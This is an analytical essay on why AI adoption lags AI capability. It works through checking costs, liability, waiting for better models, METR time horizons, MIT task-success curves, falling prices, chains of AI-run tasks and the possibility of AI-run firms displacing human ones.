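Someone usually has to check what an AI system produces, and this can use up the time saved. Suppose that a task takes a person T hours, that the AI's version is usable with probability p, and that checking it takes c hours. If the version is no good, the person starts again from scratch. Using AI then takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average. That is less than T only if

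c < p × T

The best agent in the Center for AI Safety's July tests completed about 16% of freelance projects, and the median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. At that success rate, AI saves time only if someone can check whether the work is acceptable in less than 1.8 hours. At a success rate of 70%, checking could take up to eight hours and still save time. Better models therefore help even if people have to check all the work, provided that the errors don't become harder to find.

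An undetected error can cost a firm far more than it gains from the time AI saves. If one task in a hundred contains an undetected mistake that costs $10,000, the average loss is $100 per task, which is more than an hour of most people's work is worth. This is partly why a firm might use AI to draft internal notes but not contracts, though the model is about equally good at both.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how testing can miss such errors. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that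 the doctor had already recognised the sepsis. Hospitals that held back from using the tool were not wasting a capability, because it couldn't predict sepsis as well as Epic's tests suggested.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as by estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation. Another possible reason is that simple methods predict about as well as complicated ones on such data, which would mean that little capability is going unused.

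Professional liability has a similar effect. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that count includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are old by AI standards, but a doctor who relies on a wrong answer is still liable for malpractice, however good the model is on average.

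Regulation can keep firms from using a capability that would be profitable immediately. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises AI in medical devices, and the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. If a state allowed software to authorize routine drug refills without a doctor, pharmacies might start using it within months, even if the models did not improve. Whether this would be a good idea depends on the risk to patients, which pharmacies leave out of their calculations. Public bodies may also be slow to adopt technology when there is no such trade-off. US air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious.

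Permission to use data causes disagreement inside firms as well. Mollick has argued that IT departments and cautious procedures are the main obstacle to companies using AI well. Microsoft replies that some of this apparent bureaucracy is necessary for AI to spread through a company, because a system has to identify who is asking, check what that person may see and record what each agent did. Microsoft sells software for this purpose, but the point is reasonable. An agent with access to every file at a bank could give one client's details to another. The bank has to sort out its permissions before it can safely use such an agent, so this work is part of the complementary investment that comes before the gains.

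### Waiting for a better version

A firm can also do better by waiting to use a capability that would already be profitable. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that businesses may put off buying a new technology because they expect it to improve. The faster they expect it to improve, the more they stand to lose by buying too early.

Suppose a firm plans over five years and, for simplicity, values savings equally whenever they come. Today's AI system costs 100 to install and saves 40 a year. Next year's version will cost the same to install but save 80 a year.

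| Choice | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Install now and keep it | 5 × 40 − 100 | 100 |
| Install now and replace it next year | 40 + 4 × 80 − 200 | 160 |
| Wait for next year's version | 4 × 80 − 100 | 220 |
| Wait, but no better version comes | 4 × 40 − 100 | 60 |

Installing now would be profitable, but waiting is better by 60, because the firm gives up 40 in savings and avoids paying 100 for a system it would soon replace. Fast progress can therefore widen the gap between capability and use, both by improving the models and by giving firms a reason to wait. If progress stops, and the firm knows it, waiting yields only 60 and the firm should install at once, so a slowdown can trigger the adoption that fast progress delayed.

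Firms don't know whether the better version will arrive next year. If the probability that it does is q, waiting yields 60 + 160q on average, while installing now and replacing the system if something better comes yields 100 + 60q. Waiting is better if q is above 40%. If a disappointing release led many firms to lower their estimate from 50% to 30%, they could switch from waiting to installing at about the same time. Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman reached a related result in 1984 with a more general model, in which a firm may adopt a technology it had previously passed over simply because no better one has appeared for some time.

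A firm should stop waiting once a version saves more in a single year than it costs to install, even if the firm will replace it a year later. No firm should therefore wait for a better chatbot, since opening an account costs almost nothing. Waiting makes the most sense for expensive projects built around the weaknesses of current models, such as complex software to catch errors that next year's model may not make. This fits the surveys, which find that most firms in some countries use AI but few use it deeply, although the other obstacles would produce the same pattern.

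The argument for waiting is weaker if the work carries over from one version to the next. Clean data and clear permissions are useful with any model. In the example, if 60% of the original work carried over, replacing the system would cost only 40, and installing now would be as good as waiting. A firm that is unsure about the models can therefore still start cleaning its data.

### The case for slow diffusion

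Narayanan and Kapoor combine several of these obstacles into a general argument that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to have profound effects. They think that its benefits and harms come from using it, not from developing it, and that use depends on several slow processes in a row. Developers first have to turn methods into products. People have to learn to use the products, and then organisations, laws and social norms have to change. A sudden improvement in the models speeds up only the beginning of this sequence.

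Turning a method into a product takes time because a system that usually works may be far from reliable enough to use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because developers could not safely put unfinished cars on every road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other applications where mistakes have serious consequences to develop slowly for the same reason.

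Organisations also know many things that nobody has written down. An AI system can't learn these from the internet, so developers and users may have to work them out separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make it harder to pool what they learn. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that learning in one place will often do little to speed up learning elsewhere.

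Narayanan and Kapoor stress that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, they reported in their newsletter that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI first released them. These figures are weaker evidence about late 2026, since people now use AI for much longer tasks.

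Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a large part of the economy will become automatable at once. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of that work to be telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. In May 2026 they repeated that the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation makes rapid, widespread job losses unlikely.

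Many AI researchers once expected an even longer lag. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year lag is hard to take at face value, because the later date had come 48 years closer since the survey a year earlier, and differences in wording alone can shift such forecasts by a decade or more.

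The argument for slow diffusion is stronger because it does not depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when people adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, since their forecast would have been the same after a breakthrough. For the same reason, their view is hard to test with news about models. A rapid rise in the hours and kinds of work for which established firms rely on AI would be better evidence against it.

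### How far competition and AI itself can shorten the lag

One reply is that history is a poor guide because AI reaches users so easily. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, although adoption probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, but think this has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still need time to change how they work.

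The example of reasoning models in *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that the effect can be larger. The paper acknowledges that use of reasoning rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose automatically whether to reason at length. Users did not have to learn anything or change their habits, because OpenAI had removed the step that most of them were not taking. OpenAI could do this because the obstacle was a menu in its own program, but it has no such control over a hospital's approval process.

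Competition can also make waiting expensive. In the five-year example, waiting left the firm 60 better off than installing now and then replacing the system. But if a competitor installed at once, cut its prices and took away business worth more than 60, installing now would be better. Microsoft warns that managers who don't redesign their firms' work around AI will eventually have to do so under competitive pressure, with less time and fewer options. This pressure should be strong among software firms and advertising agencies, and weak where customers can't easily go elsewhere, as with courts, tax offices and many hospitals.

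AI may also do much of the integration work itself. A model that can program can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and help draft instructions describing how the firm works. Inference Magazine expects most deployment difficulties to diminish as models become able to carry out longer tasks. In the five-year example, suppose AI cut the cost of each installation from 100 to 30. Installing now and replacing the system would then yield 300, against 290 for waiting, so the firm would install now even though it still expected better models.

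Even so, Inference Magazine expects some obstacles to remain. People will still have to take responsibility for AI systems, and a medical consultation involves explaining and comforting as well as diagnosing. The magazine forecasts that AI will add three to nine percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks. Even the lower end would be extraordinary for a rich country, so the effect could be large despite the bottlenecks.

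The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the reply much further, predicting that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes it capable enough for the supposed limits not to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies an assumption behind this disagreement, that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely used. If a model can instead develop general skills in programming and apply them to other fields with little feedback, much of the slow learning in each industry becomes unnecessary.

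Both sides are probably right about different obstacles. More capable AI should reduce the cost of writing software, organising data and adapting a system to a particular firm, since these are mostly digital tasks it already does fairly well. It may also reduce the cost of checking, although the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was too lenient to be trusted to check work alone. It can do much less about a lack of legal authority, a client who wants to deal with a person, or a packaging machine already running at full speed. The lag is therefore likely to shrink soonest in competitive businesses whose work is digital and whose mistakes are cheap to correct. Elsewhere, firms will be unable to use much of the apparent overhang until someone changes a rule or builds more physical capacity.

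## Whether AI abilities arrive in jumps or improve broadly

How suddenly firms change their work depends partly on how AI abilities arrive. If AI went from failing to succeeding at a whole class of work within a few months, many firms would have a reason to reorganise at about the same time, and workers would get little warning. If AI became slightly better at almost everything each year, workers could see the change coming. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call a sudden gain on a narrow set of tasks a "crashing wave" and broad, continuous improvement a "rising tide". They conclude that AI has so far been a rising tide, although their data end before the rapid progress of 2026.

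### How a small gain can produce a jump

The argument for crashing waves starts with tasks in which every step must succeed. If a task has n steps and an AI system gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability rⁿ.

| Steps in the task | 95% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
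| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Raising a system's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% would look like modest progress in a test of single steps. On a 20-step task, it turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The task length at which the system succeeds half the time rises from about 14 steps to about 69.

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task. If an agent can find and fix four fifths of its mistakes, 95% reliability becomes 99%, so learning to check its own work could also produce a jump. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. A model that can't operate a drawing program will fail at every step that needs one, even in a short task. This may be why success in the Center for AI Safety's tests on freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer.

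### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person typically needs for tasks a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, fits a curve to the model's success at each length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

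In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had one of about 12 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

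The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the test's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026). In May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The leading horizon was therefore probably above 16 hours by mid-2026, but the test could not measure how far above.

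The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about human working times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some apparent leaps come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

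A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length was not the main reason for these differences.

### What experienced workers thought of the results

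METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech covered a much wider range of occupations. They took tasks from O*NET, the US database Anthropic also used, and had GPT-4 select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into specific, self-contained cases of about 150 words. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

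The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed a case was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. The 60,845 ratings used a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the work. A 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements and needed no edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

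Mertens and colleagues counted a score of 7 or more as success and fitted this curve, where p is the probability of success and T is the time a person would need, in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

On this curve, the success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, from 68% for a ten-minute task to 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep.

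If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length, the MIT slope implies that it succeeds at 53% of tasks ten times as long, and METR's slope implies 34%. If tasks were chains of independent steps, it would succeed at only 0.6%. In both datasets, success falls much more slowly with task length than independent steps would imply, though METR's data come closer to that pattern.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Raters would have to misjudge working time by an implausibly large factor, typically 5.5, to account for the gap. The difference most likely comes from the kind of work, since finding a subtle bug requires getting particular things right, whereas a good plan for a staff meeting can take many forms. The slope also varied among groups of occupations, and in about half of them task length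 had no statistically significant effect.

The main evidence that AI abilities improve broadly rather than in jumps is that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Success on tasks that take about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% for the best models of mid-2024 to more than 70% for those of late 2025. Success on tasks of other lengths rose at a similar rate, by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Making models larger, however, helped mostly on short tasks.

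The same data also give a much more dramatic figure. The length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is mostly because the curve is flat. Success depends so little on task length that a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, and comparing doubling times from different tests requires care.

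If progress continued at the same pace, models would produce minimally acceptable work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, and better work than an average employee on 78% to 91%. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. They conclude that governments have several years to prepare, although workers will find it hard to escape AI by moving to other text-based tasks.

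### What the averages can hide

A smooth average can hide many sudden changes. Suppose AI goes from always failing to always succeeding at each of 1,000 tasks in a single day, with those days spread evenly over ten years. The average success rate would rise by a steady 10 percentage points a year, but each worker whose task changed would see the change happen in a day. In the MIT data, AI improved at similar rates across most groups of occupations, so a sudden change across a whole group is unlikely for the period covered. The data don't rule out jumps on individual tasks, and GPT-5 reliably succeeds at some tasks and reliably fails at others, which suggests that such jumps happen.

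The choice of tasks may also have made progress look smoother. The study used GPT-4 to exclude about 37% of the O*NET tasks, including mainly physical ones. A future jump would probably come from work that AI can't yet do at all, such as operating specialised software or dealing with a client over several weeks. The study left out most such work, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, without opening files or using other programs. Raters would also struggle to judge from such a short answer whether a two-day job was done properly. If they missed more mistakes on long tasks, the true curve would be steeper.

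Raters also judged each answer separately. If a job consisted of 20 such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the results, the 2030 success rates of 88% and 97% per task would mean that AI completed the whole job 8% and 54% of the time, respectively. Steady improvement on single tasks could therefore produce a fairly sudden change in whole jobs, though less so where a person checks the work along the way.

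### Faster progress in 2026

The newest models in the MIT study date from August 2025, and some abilities have since improved much faster. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. In the MIT data they grew about 1.5-fold a year, and at that pace the rise from 23% to 46% would take more than two and a half years.

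These were real requests at one company, so the mix of tasks may have changed. Researchers might have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or given better agents harder work, which would hide some of it. AI research also suits agents unusually well. But the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Whether AI progress is broad or narrow matters less when it is fast. Going from 30% to 80% success takes about five and a half years at the MIT pace, but only about 15 months at the pace of OpenAI's agents. Few workers or training programmes could adjust in 15 months, even if every kind of task improved together.

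Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts imply. Extrapolating METR's trend with other test results gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for 80% success in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI's internal data show, which would make the real horizon about 12 minutes. An 80% threshold is demanding, because some tasks researchers hand over may be impossible or badly described. But the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-day horizon can reliably do the work a person does in a day.

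The success rate falls from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, about as steeply as in METR's tests. Two points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, but they suggest that the flat MIT curve does not apply to AI research.

Other evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how poor the model's predictions are, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the rate increased four to ten times, depending on how METR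 fits the trend.

However, two indices that combine many tests of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, which raises test scores without changing the loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not reflect the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's loss curve, which has steepened less clearly than OpenAI's.

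The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. This would be an overhang within OpenAI's own research, and progress should slow once the company has used it up.

A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) gives a similar account of the test scores. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company's progress sped up once, and there is no reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

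The other explanation is that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal information, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it, so outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right.

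Recent progress has also been uneven. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although coding performance kept improving exponentially. The MIT study's pace is therefore probably too slow for programming and similar work in 2026, but jobs that depend on judgment may still be changing gradually.

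### Falling prices

Even if abilities improve smoothly, falling prices can make AI worth using for many tasks at about the same time. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

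Suppose a firm has 1,000 kinds of task, each costing $40 in wages. AI can do 500 of them well enough, but at very different prices.

| Number of tasks | AI cost per task now | AI cost a year later | Cheaper than $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 | $0.31 | Already |
| 200 | $60 | $4.62 | Within the year |
| 150 | $400 | $31 | Within the year |
| 50 | $2,000 | $154 | Not yet |

The number of tasks on which AI is cheaper than wages rises from 100 to 450 in a year, although AI has not learned to do anything new. If its abilities also improved at the MIT study's pace, that would add perhaps another 80 to 100 tasks. The size of the jump depends on how many tasks AI can do at first for just over what a worker is paid to do them. If AI could already do all 500 tasks for 50 cents each, a 13-fold price cut would save the firm less than 50 cents a task and change very little.

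Most short written tasks are probably in that position already, since a 700-word answer costs far less than a worker's time. Prices matter more for agents that work for hours. Fable 5 completed about 16% of the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects on a budget of up to $150 each. At the median human price of $200, trying the AI first would save about $32 in human fees on average, much less than the $150 an attempt could cost. If the AI cost a thirteenth as much, an attempt would cost at most $12, leaving about $20 to pay someone to check the result.

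Firms may save less than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Developers can train cheap models to do well on familiar tests without making them equally good at ordinary work, and the newest abilities usually start out expensive. A lower model price also does little to reduce the cost of fitting AI to a firm's work, and it doesn't reduce the cost of checking the output. In the freelance example, a second 13-fold price cut would free only about $11 more per project, so most of the gain from cheaper AI would come in the first year.

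## How slow adoption could turn sudden

Firms can respond abruptly even when AI improves smoothly. As prices fall, AI can become cheaper than human labour for many tasks in the same year. Firms may also reorganise whole jobs at once, lose customers to competitors that employ hardly anyone, or skip the early AI tools and adopt a much better kind of system later. A recession could push many firms to make overdue changes at the same time. Any of these would shorten the lag between capability and use, but each depends on conditions that may not hold.

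### Letting AI run several steps in a row

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of separate tasks and ask whether a machine could do each one more cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also considers the order of the tasks. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, the data scientist has to request and check the draft. If AI also fetches and analyses the data, and uses the results directly in the report, the data scientist still checks only the draft. The paper calls such a run of AI steps a chain.

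Let t be the time a person needs to request and check one attempt, and let the AI complete each step with probability q₁, q₂ and so on. If the person keeps trying until the whole chain succeeds, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain leaves t, the human time per attempt, the same but lowers the chance of success. Suppose that each attempt takes the data scientist 60 minutes to request and check, and that AI gets both the analysis and the draft right 95% of the time. With retries, that averages 63 minutes of human time. Now suppose the data scientist can fetch the data by hand in 18 minutes. AI succeeds at this step 90% of the time, but supervising it as a separate task, also at 60 minutes an attempt, would average 67 minutes, so on its own the step should stay with the data scientist. As part of the chain, however, it adds only seven minutes, so handing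 it to AI saves 11 minutes, a saving that wouldn't show up in a study that judged each task separately.

How much a firm gains from AI therefore depends on where the steps suited to AI fall in the sequence of work. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a worker can either do each one by hand in five minutes or have AI try it and spend one minute checking each attempt. AI always succeeds at five of the steps and succeeds at the other five only 10% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes at least 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, the worker can check them all at once and the job takes 26 minutes. Demirer and colleagues give teaching as an example. A lecturer can hand over background research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, but a tutor does the same kind of work between exchanges with a student.

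Because of chains, a small improvement in AI can also change a whole job. In one of the paper's examples, a specialist paid 5 an hour spends one hour on the first step and another handing the work over. A second worker, paid 2 an hour, then needs four hours to do the second step alone, or one hour per attempt with AI. AI quality, a, is the probability that AI succeeds at the second step. The first step is much harder for AI, which succeeds at it with probability a⁶ and at both steps in a row with probability a⁷.

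| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Labour cost | Specialist's hours | Second worker's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Both steps by hand | 18.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | AI helps with the second step | 14.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.76 | AI helps with the second step | 12.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.78 | AI runs both steps | 11.4 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | AI runs both steps | 4.2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1.00 | AI runs both steps | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

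The specialist's job disappears at a quality of about 0.77. At that point the two arrangements cost the same, so the firm gains almost nothing from the change that eliminates the job. The large savings come later, as quality rises further. Total working time increases at first, from 3.3 hours to 5.7, because the second worker has to request and check several failed attempts. It falls below the earlier level only when quality passes about 0.84. Whom firms hire could therefore change suddenly without a sudden fall in employment.

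The example generously assumes that the second worker notices every AI failure, including mistakes in specialist work that this worker can't do. At a quality of 0.78, AI fails at the whole chain in more than four attempts out of five. If the checker needs the skills for both steps, and so earns 7 an hour, the firm would not switch until quality reached about 0.92. The two jobs would then merge into one skilled job instead of the specialist's work disappearing.

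Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in 872 US occupations with about 18,000 tasks. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to see which tasks people do with AI, and had the language model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order. Tasks done with AI came in runs of 1.45 tasks on average, well above the average they found when they shuffled the tasks within each occupation 1,000 times.

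They also found less use of AI in occupations whose AI-suited tasks are scattered. Their measure of scatter counts each run of neighbouring AI-suited tasks as one piece of work, counts every other task as its own piece, and divides the number of pieces by the number of tasks. An occupation with five tasks, of which two neighbours suit AI, has four pieces and scores 4/5, or 0.8. Among occupations with the same share of AI-suited tasks, the share of tasks done with AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower when the score was 0.1 higher. The relationship was not statistically significant under a stricter definition of which tasks suit AI.

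The third test compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and the same held for the task just after. When Demirer and colleagues compared only tasks that involve the same detailed activity, the gap fell to four or five points, and tasks two places away made no difference.

These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for sudden change. Neighbouring tasks tend to be alike, so AI may simply suit both. People could also have given Claude each task in a separate conversation and checked every answer, in which case there was no chain. The order of tasks is uncertain too. When Demirer and colleagues reworded their request to the language model, two wordings typically produced the same order for about four in five pairs of tasks. Above all, the data are a snapshot, so they can't show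 whether jobs change abruptly as AI improves. But an average run of 1.45 tasks means that more than half of the runs are single tasks, so if the theory is right, most of the reorganisation is still to come.

Even if each firm reorganised overnight, the economy could still change slowly, because firms would reorganise at different times. Suppose each firm reorganises when AI quality reaches a certain threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.90. If quality rises by 0.02 a year, a tenth of firms reorganise each year, and if it rises by 0.10, half do.

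Demirer and colleagues show that many rigid firms that differ in how well they use the same AI can produce a smooth relationship between labour and output across the whole economy. But this result takes the design of jobs as given. In their model, firms share the same expectations about AI and all choose the same job design, so the result doesn't imply that firms would redesign jobs at different times. Real firms differ in their wages, software and rules, which should spread the changes out, but they also rent the same few AI models, which improve for all of them on the same day. Sudden change is therefore more plausible within one industry whose firms work in similar ways, such as insurance claims handling, than across the economy.

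### When AI-run firms replace human ones

So far the firm has stayed in business and changed its jobs, but it could instead lose its customers to a new firm made up almost entirely of AI. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind explore this possibility with a model of how people and AI systems form firms. They stress that their results are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

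The model distinguishes competence, which is how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers do them together. In the paper's main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here L is the firm's competence and c is its coordination ability. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the cost of coordinating. With more colleagues, workers spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand work over and drift towards their own goals. Output per worker is highest when the firm's size is

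1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| Coordination, c | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × L |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × L |
| 1 or more | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

Greater competence makes every worker more productive without changing the best size for a firm, whereas better coordination increases that size. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times as large but only about doubles output per worker. When coordination is above 1, each additional worker adds more than the last, and output per worker grows without limit. In a large enough market, a single AI firm then ends up with almost all of the production. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to prevent this in practice.

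People can lose their jobs suddenly long before AI reaches that level. In the example, some people score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and others the reverse. The formula for competence penalises imbalance, so each person has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 in both skills is therefore better than any one of these specialists, but worse than the team if it coordinates equally well.

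Suppose a copy of this AI costs 1 and people won't work for less than 1. A human team with a coordination ability of 0.75 produces 13.8 per worker. A firm of AI copies produces 12.2 per copy if their coordination ability is 0.80, 13.4 at 0.84 and 14.1 at 0.86. AI becomes the cheaper producer at about 0.85, and all 12 specialists in the example lose their jobs. Output per copy rises by about 5% between 0.84 and 0.86, which is enough to take the AI firm from slightly worse than the human team to slightly better.

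The same model produces gradual job losses inside firms that mix people and AI. When AI's coordination ability stays at 0.96 and its score in both skills rises from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none at a score of about 3.3. People and AI complement each other in such a firm, so each improvement shifts the best mix only slightly. When they work better apart, no mix is worth running and buyers choose whichever kind of firm is cheaper, so employment depends on whether human firms have the lower price.

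Improving coordination can also make gradual job loss sudden. Imas and colleagues show that people might first lose jobs slowly inside mixed firms, then lose many at once when AI-only firms become cheaper. A few years of gradual change would therefore be poor evidence that later change will be gradual too.

But wages might give some warning. In the model, with one type of worker and both human and AI firms operating, the ratio of pay to the cost of AI equals the ratio of human firms' output per worker to AI firms'. With the outputs above, that ratio is 1.13 when AI's coordination ability is 0.80 and falls to 1 at about 0.85. Workers would lose about 11% of their pay before any of them lost a job. If a minimum wage or a long contract kept pay from falling, they would lose their jobs sooner.

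The weakest point in the case for dislocation is that the model doesn't include how long changes take. "Sudden" means that employment jumps at a certain level of AI ability, because the model assumes that competition puts the best set of firms in place immediately. Real AI-run firms would have to win customers and obtain licences, and someone would have to be liable for their mistakes. If they started with 1% of an industry's sales, they would take 5.6 years to reach half by doubling their share every year, or 17 months by doubling it every quarter. A translation service might grow as fast as the quarterly rate, but an auditor or a hospital could not. Human firms would also respond by using more AI, which would make the gradual case more likely.

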